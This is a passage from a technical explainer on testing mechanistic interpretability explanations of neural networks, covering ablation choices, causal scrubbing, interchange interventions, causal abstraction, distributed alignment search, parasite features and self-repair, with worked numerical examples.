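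The second recommendation assumes that the mean is taken over indirect-object prompts. As with resampling, only prompts from the task reliably preserve the information that a name comes next. In the comments on the post, a reader argued that a mean over ordinary web text should work as well as zero for the first purpose, and one of the researchers agreed.

### Sparse models and mean ablation

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced each activation outside the circuit with its mean over general training data. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero (about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models). Each neuron then has only a few connections, which should make circuits easier to read. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15. A model that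 always gave the right answer a probability of 86% would have that loss.

One algorithm for finding circuits fixed every node outside the circuit at its mean activation over the training data. This mean doesn't preserve what the prompts of one task have in common, so the circuit has to compute whatever it needs of that information. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same loss on the training data. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Replacing only the nodes in the circuits severely damaged performance, so by this test the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

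The pruned models often gave badly calibrated probabilities, so the researchers also rescaled and shifted the models' final scores. The reported loss therefore measures the circuit together with this correction. The researchers say it is unclear whether the correction is principled in general.

A circuit test could not show what the nodes compute, so the researchers spent about one working day on each of three circuits, interpreting the nodes and checking the descriptions with further swaps. The circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The unpruned model made this mistake. This result supports their account of the computation more directly than a low loss after mean ablation, which they call an imperfect measure of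 faithfulness.

*Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, gives stronger reasons for doubt. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. However, it mostly used zero ablation, which produced smaller circuits than mean ablation in nearly every comparison, so the results don't apply directly to the original circuits. The author later wrote that mean ablation might have been more faithful, although it would have required about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

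One experiment ran the pruning algorithm on an absurd task. After a sentence such as "when Rita went home,", the circuit had to predict "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The task was harder than the ordinary pronoun task, which needed about 10 nodes. But there was no reason for the model to contain a mechanism for the absurd task, so the algorithm had built a new one out of existing parts by selecting which nodes to remove.

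In other circuits, individual nodes behaved differently after pruning. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. In another circuit, an attention head attended equally to every token in the pruned model but mainly to the name in the original. The pruned model still worked because its remaining value nodes responded strongly only to names.

Pruning also changed the model's behaviour on new inputs. The pruning prompts contained two names of opposite gender, and the model had to choose the pronoun for the first. A circuit can succeed on these by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to that of the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on those same-gender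 prompts, so it could not have been relying on this shortcut.

Part of the problem came from layer normalization, a step that rescales the vector in the residual stream to a standard size. After pruning, fewer nodes add to the vector, so it is shorter and the final rescaling amplifies what is left. A small contribution to the right answer can then have a large effect. With the scaling factors fixed at their values in the original model, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss, but they did not consistently behave more like the original model on new inputs.

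A commenter suggested another remedy, which is to remove random or adversarially chosen subsets of the outside nodes. If the experimenter always removes all of them at once, the algorithm can choose a set whose effects happen to cancel, and varying the subset would make this harder. Causal scrubbing similarly draws new replacements in each run, so a circuit can't rely on one fixed set of values.

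### Zero and mean ablation compared across tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether the same parts of a model matter for different examples of a task, and whether those parts are specific to that task. They studied five language models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, the indirect-object task and science questions. They also checked whether using zero or the mean as the replacement value changed their conclusions.

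Replacing every part of these models one at a time would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effect of each replacement. The simplest estimate multiplies the difference between two activations by the slope of the output with respect to the activation. For f(a) = a² with a reference activation of +1 and a source activation of −1, the difference is −2 and the slope at +1 is 2, so the estimate is −4, but the real effect is zero. EAP-IG, the method of Hanna and colleagues, averages the slope at several points between the two inputs. In this example, the average slope over the whole interval is zero, which gives the correct estimate. Li and Subramani also used relevance patching (RelP), which changes how the slopes are computed.

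For each example, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest estimated effects. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of its examples. They then replaced the circuit itself rather than its surroundings, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from replacing a random set of parts of the same size and composition. The difference, divided by the model's normal accuracy, measures how necessary the circuit is. To measure specificity, they took the damage from replacing the task's own circuit and subtracted the average damage from replacing the other tasks' circuits.

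| Circuit units and search method | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity, zero | Specificity, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The conclusions were the same with either value. Circuits made of heads and MLPs were necessary for their tasks but hardly specific to them. With EAP-IG, replacing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as replacing the task's own, because the circuits shared most of their parts. In one model, all six circuits had 17 parts in common, 14 of them MLPs. Such a circuit can pass a test of necessity while revealing little about how the model does that particular task.

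Neuron circuits were much more specific, but varied between examples. Only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 89% of the heads and MLPs found by EAP-IG. The indirect-object task was an exception on specificity, since replacing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

The search method had a larger effect than the replacement value. Switching from zero to the mean changed the average necessity by at most 0.05, but switching from EAP-IG to RelP lowered it from 0.56 to 0.11 for heads and MLPs. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped less on average (0.23) than the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks (0.56).

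These results don't contradict those of Miller and colleagues. Li and Subramani replaced a small part of each model and subtracted the damage caused by replacing a comparable random set, which probably removes much of the general disruption caused by an unusual value. A test of whether a circuit is sufficient replaces nearly everything else in the model and usually has no such control, so the replacement value can affect the score more. Li and Subramani also repeated their experiments only with the mean, so resampling could still give different results.

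## Tests in which the swap should change the output

Causal scrubbing and the usual circuit tests use replacements that should leave the network's performance unchanged. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter makes the same swap in the network and in the explanation, and the swap may change the answer.

In the digit network, the reference input (called the base input in the literature on this method) is (2, 1, 5), and the source is (8, 0, 3). The claim is that A checks whether the first digit is above 3.

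1. Run the network on (8, 0, 3) and record A's activation.
2. Run the network on (2, 1, 5), but replace A's activation with the recorded one.
3. Make the same swap in the explanation. A′ takes the value "yes" from the source and B′ keeps the value "no" from the reference, so D′ outputs "true".
4. Compare the two outputs.

Without the swap, the answer is "false", so the explanation predicts that the swap will change the output to "true". Suppose instead that the researcher has assigned the computations to the wrong nodes and thinks A checks the second digit. The source's second digit is 0, so A′ would take the value "no" and the explanation would predict "false". The network would still output "true", so this one swap would expose the mistake.

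The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Let net(r, s) be the network's output on reference r with the activation from source s, and expl(r, s) the explanation's output after the matching swap. For n pairs of inputs,

IIA = (number of pairs for which net(r, s) = expl(r, s)) / n.

The Stanford AI Lab describes networks that do a task perfectly but have an imperfect IIA, because they don't solve it the way the explanation claims. Researchers can also train a network to give the explanation's answer after each swap, which pushes it towards the structure they want it to have.

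### Pairs that should change the answer

IIA may be high only because most of the swaps should have changed nothing. Suppose C has access to all three digits but passes on only the third, and D still doesn't use C's output. A researcher claims that C is a backup for A, so in the explanation C′ also checks whether the first digit is above 3, and D′ outputs "true" if A′, B′ or C′ outputs "yes".

The claim about C is false, but replacing C's activation changes the explanation's answer only if the first two digits of the reference input are both 3 or less and the first digit of the source input is above 3. This is true of 0.16 × 0.6 = 9.6% of random pairs. On all other pairs, the explanation predicts no change, which matches the network's behavior, since D doesn't depend on C.

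| Pairs tested | IIA of the true claim about A | IIA of the false claim about C |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 100% | 90.4% |
| Half should change the answer | 100% | 50% |
| All should change the answer | 100% | 0% |

A part with no function at all would get an IIA of 90.4%, which looks good to a reader who doesn't know this. A paper should therefore report IIA separately for pairs where the swap should change the answer and pairs where it should not.

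Pairs that should leave the answer unchanged are still useful, particularly if the source has a different answer from the reference. Suppose a researcher mistakes D for the node that checks the first digit. If the reference is (2, 7, 1) and the source is (1, 0, 5), neither first digit is above 3, so the answer should stay "true". But D's activation contains the source's whole answer, so the network outputs "false". This shows that D carries more information than the researcher claimed.

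### The theory of causal abstraction

Interchange interventions are based on the theory of causal abstraction, which treats the network and the explanation as two causal models. Each is a set of variables with rules for computing them from one another. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the central condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

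Here L is the network and H is the explanation. L_i is the network after an intervention i that fixes some of its activations, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the explanation. The map τ translates a full set of activations into values of the explanation's variables. The condition requires that intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same values as making the corresponding intervention on the explanation.

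*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not show where each variable of the explanation is in the network. A constructive abstraction specifies this by assigning a separate group of the network's variables to each variable of the explanation.

IIA tests only part of the condition. It uses activations from real inputs and compares only the final outputs, so the experimenter never has to specify τ for the nodes in between. An explanation with several intermediate nodes can therefore have an IIA of 100% without being a valid abstraction.

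### Differences from causal scrubbing

In *A Comparison of Causal Scrubbing, Causal Abstractions, and Related Methods* (2023), Erik Jenner, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Egor Zverev found that each of the two tests accepts some explanations that the other rejects.

| | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted effect of a swap | None | Whatever the explanation gives, including a new answer |
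| What the experimenter compares | The network's average score before and after the swaps | The outputs of the network and the explanation for each pair |
| Swaps in one run | As many as the hypothesis permits | One in the early papers, several in later ones |
| Graph | Treeified, so one node can have different activations on different paths | Usually the original graph |

The false claim about C gets a perfect score under causal scrubbing because D does not depend on C, so resampling C from any source has no effect on D. The claim fails an interchange intervention on C whenever the explanation predicts a changed answer, because the network's answer stays the same.

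Causal scrubbing also accepts the empty hypothesis in which every node holds a copy of the whole input. The other methods reject it because they compare the explanation's answer with the network's after a swap, and this hypothesis gives no answer when one node holds a copy of the source and another holds a copy of the reference.

In other cases, making many swaps at once helps. Jenner et al. describe a network with five identical nodes, each of which checks whether a number is between 5 and 10. The network outputs the majority verdict. A false explanation claims that two of the nodes check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and the fifth checks both, and that the network outputs "true" if at least four nodes output "yes".

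If the experimenter replaces one activation at a time, this explanation has an IIA of 100%, because neither the network's output nor the explanation's ever changes. In the network, the other four nodes outweigh the replaced one. In the explanation, the other four nodes all output "yes" when the number is in the range, and at least two of them output "no" when it isn't.

Replacing two activations exposes the error. With 7 as the reference and 1 as the source for both "at least 5" nodes, the explanation gets only three "yes" votes and outputs "false". The network also gets three, but three is still a majority, so it outputs "true".

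Causal scrubbing detects the error too. Suppose the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18, all equally likely. The network outputs "true" only on 7, so a third of the time. When the reference is 7, the sources for the "at least 5" nodes can be 7 or 18, and 18 makes the real node output "no". The sources for the "at most 10" nodes can be 7 or 1, and 1 also makes the real node output "no". Each of these four nodes therefore outputs "yes" half the time, while the fifth always does. A majority requires "yes" from at least two of the four, which has probability 11/16. The scrubbed model thus outputs "true" in only 11/48, or 23%, of runs.

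The treeified graph lets causal scrubbing mix more inputs. Suppose A feeds B and C, B feeds C and D, and C feeds D. On the ordinary graph, D receives one activation from B and one from C, so swaps can make its output depend on at most two inputs. On the treeified graph, C and D each have their own copy of B, so D's output can depend on three inputs. Jenner et al. consider this the only way in which causal scrubbing is stricter than the other methods. A commenter on their post preferred to call causal scrubbing more expressive, because it lets a researcher claim that a head matters to one later head and not to others.

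### Checking one step at a time

The post also discusses a third approach, locally consistent abstractions, which Jenner had proposed earlier. The researcher specifies or learns a translation τ from each node's activation to the value of the matching variable. The test then checks, for every variable X of the explanation,

f_X(τ(parents)) = τ(f_N(parents)),

where f_X is the rule for X in the explanation and f_N is the computation of the matching node in the network. In the digit network, the experimenter gives D some activations from A and B, translates D's output and compares it with what D′ computes from the translated activations. The test never follows an effect further than the next node.

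This approach rejects the claim that C is a backup for A. C passes on only the third digit, so no translation of it can recover whether the first digit is above 3. But the approach can accept an explanation that omits something the network uses. If a network contains two copies of the same circuit and averages their outputs, an explanation that names only one copy will often pass. The other methods would reject it, because replacing one copy's activation leaves the other contributing half of the output.

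A local test also adds up the errors from each step without letting them compound. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers, and the explanation describes the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, so the local test measures only a small error. But a double pendulum is chaotic, so after enough steps the two simulations end up in completely different places. Causal scrubbing and IIA would then count the explanation as completely wrong.

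Every valid causal abstraction passes both the local test and the interchange test. There are probably no other implications between the methods, although Jenner and his co-authors had not written out a counterexample for every pair. Jenner doubted that researchers should always want the strictest test, because stricter tests make acceptable explanations harder to find and perhaps longer. He hoped strictness would help explanations hold up on new kinds of input, but thought nobody really knew how much it helps.

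### Combinations that never occur in normal use

A swap that should change the answer may put the network in a state that no input in the dataset produces. In the dataset where the first digit always equals the second, A and B always agree. If the reference is (2, 2, 5) and the source is (8, 8, 3), swapping A's activation gives D a "yes" from A and a "no" from B. The explanation predicts "true", because D needs only one "yes". Another network, in which D requires a "yes" from both, would give the same answers on the whole dataset but output "false" after the swap.

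Causal scrubbing can't distinguish these two networks on this dataset, because it preserves the combinations of values that each node of the explanation normally receives. The interchange intervention can distinguish them because it creates other combinations. This is an advantage for a researcher who plans to edit activations and needs to know how the network responds to unusual combinations. But if the researcher only wants to explain the network's behaviour on this dataset, "at least one" and "both" are equally good descriptions, and rejecting one of them may be unfair.

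This concern is why the Redwood team warned that a hypothesis could fail a test with deliberate changes even if it was right about its intended distribution. Causal scrubbing has a milder version of the problem, since it also combines activations from different inputs.

### Searching for a feature across neurons

So far, a swap has replaced the whole activation of a node, but a network may spread one variable across many neurons and store others in the same neurons. Suppose two neurons together store the results of both checks in the digit network. With a = 1 if the first digit is above 3, b = 1 if the second is, and 0 otherwise, the neurons output

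n1 = a − b and n2 = a + b.

On the reference (2, 1, 5), a and b are both 0. On the source (8, 9, 3), they are both 1, so n1 is 0 and n2 is 2. We want to transfer a without b. Replacing n1 changes nothing, since it is 0 on both inputs, and replacing n2 transfers both a and b.

Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees solves the problem. The new coordinates are (n1 + n2)/√2 = √2·a and (n2 − n1)/√2 = √2·b. The experimenter replaces the first with its value from the source and rotates back, which gives n1 = 1 and n2 = 1, the intended values for a = 1 and b = 0.

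Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, learns such a change of coordinates. The experimenter chooses how many of the new coordinates to swap and starts with an arbitrary rotation. For many pairs of inputs, the method makes the swap in the rotated coordinates, rotates back, runs the rest of the network, and compares the output with the one the explanation predicts. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to make the outputs agree more often.

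An early application used a small network trained on hierarchical equality. Given four objects, the network should output "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, the researchers could not locate the two comparisons in separate groups of neurons, but they found them by using a rotation within a hidden layer.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

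A rotation is only one kind of map, and a more flexible one could find features that the network doesn't encode along straight directions. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, given these assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
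- Every layer is injective, meaning that different inputs always lead to different activations.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The order in which the network computes its layers is compatible with the order of steps in the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on an activation identifying its input. A flexible enough map can therefore determine the input from the activation, compute the value of the algorithm's variable and write it into the coordinates that the experimenter will swap. After the swap, the inverse map can send the new mixture of coordinates to an activation that produces the required output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

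The researchers also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They used a three-layer network on hierarchical equality and compared rotations with reversible neural networks as maps. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the comparisons were easier to find earlier in the network. With reversible networks, which are more flexible, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. These maps even reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. For one algorithm, which copies the first object and does the rest in a single step, IIA stayed at about 50% with every map. The researchers suspect that the maps were too small for it.

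They then tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the sentence had the form "A and B ... A gave to" or "A and B ... B gave to". Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but the flexible maps matched the algorithm to models of every size. For models with random weights, the match was perfect. In the largest model, a map with eight layers had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A rotation had a nearly perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained.

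The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover the results for untrained models. Untrained models are also a useful control. If a map scores as well on a copy of the network with random weights, its score is not evidence about what the trained network learned.

Sutter and colleagues call this choice a dilemma. Restricting the maps to rotations assumes that the network stores its variables along straight directions, which may be false, but dropping the restriction makes the test meaningless. Research on probes had the same problem, since a complex enough probe can learn a property by itself. Researchers never agreed on how to balance a probe's complexity against its accuracy.

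Causal scrubbing is open to a similar objection, because it lets researchers rewrite the network's graph in any way that preserves its outputs. In the comments on the comparison post, Jenner argued that if every such rewrite is allowed, a hypothesis is no longer a precise claim about the original computation.

### Replies and restrictions

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, because it needs perfect information about the activations and the network. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, IIA was low. Testing on new names, or on other inputs that the map could not have memorized, would therefore catch some spurious matches. It would miss others, because the maps in their main experiments did generalize to unseen test examples.

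Geiger, Harding and Icard build the restriction into their definition, under which a network implements an algorithm only relative to a chosen class of maps. They show why the choice matters with a circuit for hierarchical equality. One of its variables, d1, records whether the first two objects match, and another, d2, is the final answer. No variable records whether the last two objects match, but they match exactly when d1 and d2 are equal, so a map that compares d1 and d2 creates the missing variable. The circuit then counts as implementing an algorithm that compares both pairs separately, though it is doubtful that it should.

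The same paper supports the use of linear maps by citing many studies that found variables along linear directions in language models, for tasks from arithmetic to factual recall. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store variables non-linearly. They encode a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length, which a linear map can't separate.

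The problem remains even when maps are restricted to linear ones. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can join two directions that are unrelated in the network, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that steers the output.

The main example is a false rule of English in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". Suppose a model stores gender as a number g, which is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", but never uses g to choose the verb. It uses another number, n, and makes the verb singular when n is negative and plural when n is positive. For both "the man" and "the woman", n is −0.5.

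We now swap only the component of (g, n) along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. This component is −1.5/√2 for "the man" and 0.5/√2 for "the woman". Replacing the first with the second adds 1 to both g and n, so (−1, −0.5) becomes (0, 0.5). Since n is now positive, the model predicts "are". The false rule predicts this change, so it passes the test, although gender does not affect the verb in normal use.

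The researchers found this kind of match in Pythia 1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the coordinates. The combined map is only slightly more flexible than the usual rotation. They also proved that rotations alone can produce such matches under stricter conditions.

The rule about gender is implausible, but the same thing happened with a plausible claim about addition. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and researchers had suggested that it stores a variable for carrying the one. In 27 + 64, the units add up to 11, so there is a carry. Replacing the variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find this variable, but such swaps worked with directions found using the slightly more flexible map.

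The researchers removed these directions to test whether the model uses them. Accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of directions. They conclude that the directions are enough to control the answer but not necessary for addition. The result is strong evidence that the model doesn't use these directions, but not proof, because the drop is slightly larger than the variation among the random removals and other parts of a model can compensate for a missing one.

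In an earlier dispute over a similar problem, Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that a swap can work by combining a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a match using a direction without a direct effect is not necessarily false, because a real representation need not line up neatly with the directions that later layers read. *Parasite Features* accepts that this geometry alone does not settle whether a match is false. It objects that the two directions are causally unrelated, as gender and verb number are in English, and that a successful swap can't show whether they are related.

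## When a wrong explanation passes or a right one fails

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation's prediction that the permitted swaps will leave the network's average performance unchanged. In a comment on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, Buck Shlegeris pointed out that a false explanation can pass by making a true prediction. Interchange interventions have a similar weakness, since a flexible enough map can make a false rule fit a network. An explanation can also describe each computation correctly and still fail, because the swaps put the network into states it never reaches in normal use.

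### Omitted parts that oppose the behaviour

GPT-2's circuit for the indirect-object task includes negative name-mover heads, which lower the score of the right name while other heads raise it. Redwood Research suggests that a network may need such parts because a heuristic like copying a name doesn't always apply, and something has to suppress it when it doesn't. On inputs where the heuristic works, the inhibiting parts only hurt performance. An explanation that leaves them out overestimates the heuristic's contribution.

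Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit difference, a second head adds 1, and a negative head subtracts 1, for a total of 3. A researcher's explanation names only the first head. To test it, the researcher replaces the other two heads' activations with activations from prompts with unrelated names, so their contributions average zero. The logit difference still averages 3, so the explanation scores 100% although it omits two of the three heads. If the researcher adds the negative head to the explanation, the difference falls to 2 and the score to 67%, which shows that something else is missing.

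Gains and losses can also cancel between inputs. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* shows this with two small graphs. The first graph receives two bits and should output 1 if exactly one is 1, but it always returns the first bit. To test the false hypothesis that it returns the second bit, causal scrubbing preserves the second bit and randomizes the first.

| Input | Correct answer | Graph's answer | Original error | Average error after the swaps |
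|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 before and after resampling, so the hypothesis passes. The study counts this as 100% of the loss recovered, but the formula for loss recovered divides by zero here because shuffled labels also give an error of 0.5.

The second graph does much better than chance. It adds up a list of numbers but always gives a result 2 too high. The last number is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and under the false hypothesis, this number doesn't matter. In a quarter of runs, the swap replaces 1 with −1 and the error falls to 0. In another quarter, it replaces −1 with 1 and the error rises to 4. In the remaining half, the number doesn't change and the error stays at 2. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for shuffled labels, so the false hypothesis recovers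 100% of the loss.

Both failures are easy to see on individual inputs. In the second example, the average error falls from 2 to 1 on lists that end in 1, and rises from 2 to 3 on lists that end in −1. The mistake would also have been visible with squared error, because its average rises from 4 to 6. The study recommends examining the loss on individual inputs and being especially careful with networks that do badly on the task. A network that is already perfect can't improve on some inputs to offset getting worse on others.

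In the comments, one participant defended using the average loss with Redwood's argument that an explanation need not cover noise. Another replied that a heuristic with no effect on the average might be crucial on new data, or that a leftover memorized circuit might ruin performance there. This objection is hard to dismiss because predicting performance on new data was one of the reasons given for explaining the average loss.

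### Related errors drawn separately

Separate draws can make a network look better than it is by breaking a correlation between its errors. For two quantities X and Y,

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y).

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if X and Y tend to be high or low together. Taking X and Y from independently chosen inputs makes the covariance zero, which lowers the variance of X + Y if the covariance was positive.

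Redwood Research gives the example of the neuron that carries two features, u and v. With the numbers used earlier, its interference term, 2uv, is 8 or −8 on one input in 16 and zero on the rest, so the average loss is 4. A researcher can rewrite this term as X + Y, where X and Y both equal uv. Each has a variance of 16/16 = 1, and their covariance is also 1.

- Both from the same input: 1 + 1 + 2 × 1 = 4.
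- Each from its own input: 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

The loss halves from 4 to 2, although the researcher has learned nothing new about the network. This reduction can hide another mistake. If the hypothesis also omits a useful part, and that omission adds 2 to the loss, the total returns to 4 and the hypothesis appears to explain everything.

A score that rises when a hypothesis becomes more specific is a warning sign, as in experiments 3c and 3d on the parenthesis classifier. The remedy is to repeat the test with both terms drawn from the same input. If the covariance between the terms is negative, drawing them from separate inputs has the opposite effect, because it increases the variance and can make a good explanation look bad.

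### Answers that leak in through the sources

The experimenter's choice of sources can also give the scrubbed model information that the network never had. In Redwood's example, each input consists of a number and a setting that is EASY or HARD with equal probability. The task is to give the last bit of the number's hash (a scrambled version of the number that is hard to predict without computing it). The network can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know".

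| Setting | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The network can't compute the hash, so its guesses are right half the time. Guessing scores an average of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 points on EASY and (10 − 20)/2 = −5 points on HARD. The network uses the best strategy, which is to guess on EASY and say "I don't know" on HARD, and averages (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25 points.

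A false hypothesis claims that the network guesses on EASY but gives the correct answer on HARD. Both graphs have only an input and an output node, so the experimenter replaces the whole input with another for which the hypothesis gives the same output. The experimenter then scores the network's answer against the original input.

Suppose the original input is HARD and its correct answer is 1. According to the hypothesis, this input is interchangeable with HARD inputs whose correct answer is 1 and with EASY inputs on which the network guesses 1. With a replacement from the first group, the network answers "I don't know" and scores 0. With one from the second, it answers 1 and scores 10. The two groups are equally large, so the average score is 5.

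If the original input is EASY and the network guesses 1 on it, the source comes from the same two groups. An EASY source produces the same guess as before, worth 0.5 points on average, and a HARD source produces "I don't know", so the average is 0.25 points. Over both settings, the scrubbed model scores (5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625 points, more than ten times the network's score.

The sampling procedure uses the correct answer to choose the source, so it does the part of the task that the network can't. A researcher who treats any high score as a success would accept the hypothesis. Requiring the two averages to match would lead to its rejection, unless a second mistake lowered the score by the right amount. Comparing individual answers also reveals the problem, because the network never gives a definite answer on HARD and the scrubbed model does so half the time.

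### Later parts that compensate

A part of a network can look unimportant because other parts take over when an experimenter replaces its output. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's preferred answer.

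In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution after the replacement. MLPs near the end of the model, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in GPT-2 and suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But the 7-billion-parameter model showed the same behaviour and was trained without dropout.

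The replacement value can determine whether a backup part activates. Redwood describes a hypothetical network trained with dropout that normally uses parts M1 and M2, but switches to M3 when M2 is zero. Setting M2 to zero activates M3, which makes M2 look irrelevant. Replacing M2's value with one from another input gives the rest of the network a normal value, so M3 stays inactive and performance drops. Resampling doesn't always prevent backups from activating, since McGrath and colleagues found self-repair while using it.

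Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced individual attention heads while several models processed ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If replacing a head removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

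Possibly 30% of this repair needs no backup part at all. It comes from the final layer normalization, which often amplifies what remains after a removal, as it did in the pruned sparse models. If it divides the residual stream by S before the removal and by S′ afterwards, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution.

If the original logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and the direct contribution falls by 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the scale moved in this direction in 91% of cases with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

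Self-repair mainly distorts the results of tests that replace a few parts and leave the rest free to respond. If the experimenter replaces everything outside a circuit, backups outside it can't compensate. But a search that replaces one part at a time may miss both a part and its backup, because the backup compensates when the part is replaced and does nothing while the part is intact.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for backups to a set of primary parts that the researcher supplies. The method removes each candidate once with the primary parts present and once with them absent, then ranks the candidates by how much larger the effect is without the primary parts. The effect is the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the tokens' original probabilities, so measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

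The second measurement is necessary because, in the intact network, a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part. The proof is a network whose output stays at 1 as long as either the primary part or its backup works.

| Candidate | Only the candidate removed | Only the primary part removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Irrelevant part | 1 | 1 | 1 |

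In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, removing the three main name-mover heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight known backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution. The method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method using only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the first method's success rate dropped to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on how much damage this causes.

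They also removed the main heads while holding the method's top eight candidates at their normal outputs, so that the candidates could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, which confirms that the selected heads take part in the repair. Adding them to the main circuit made its response to losing the main heads more like the full model's, reducing the discrepancy from 0.47 to 0.24. Heads chosen by a simpler ranking reduced it to 0.18, but removing them imitated the removal of the known backups less closely.

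The evidence for other mechanisms is weaker. The scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. The method also requires the researcher to already know which primary parts to remove.

### Mismatched activations and accumulated errors

A correct description of what each part contributes to the answer can fail if the test mixes activations that never occur together. Suppose that on each input a number k is 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, regardless of whether a feature is present. Part A outputs k when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, while part B always outputs k. The next part divides A's output by B's and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5. In a normal run, the result is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, so the network is always right.

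A researcher correctly claims that A indicates whether the feature is present and that B carries no information about the answer. But causal scrubbing takes the two activations from different inputs. If A outputs 1 and B outputs 4, the result is 0.25 and the network wrongly answers "no". Three of the nine possible combinations of k produce a wrong "no", so the scrubbed model misses a third of the inputs that have the feature.

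Drawing A and B from the same input solves the problem. A more informative remedy is to add k to the description of both parts, so that their sources must have the same k. If the score then recovers, the researcher learns that the scales have to match.

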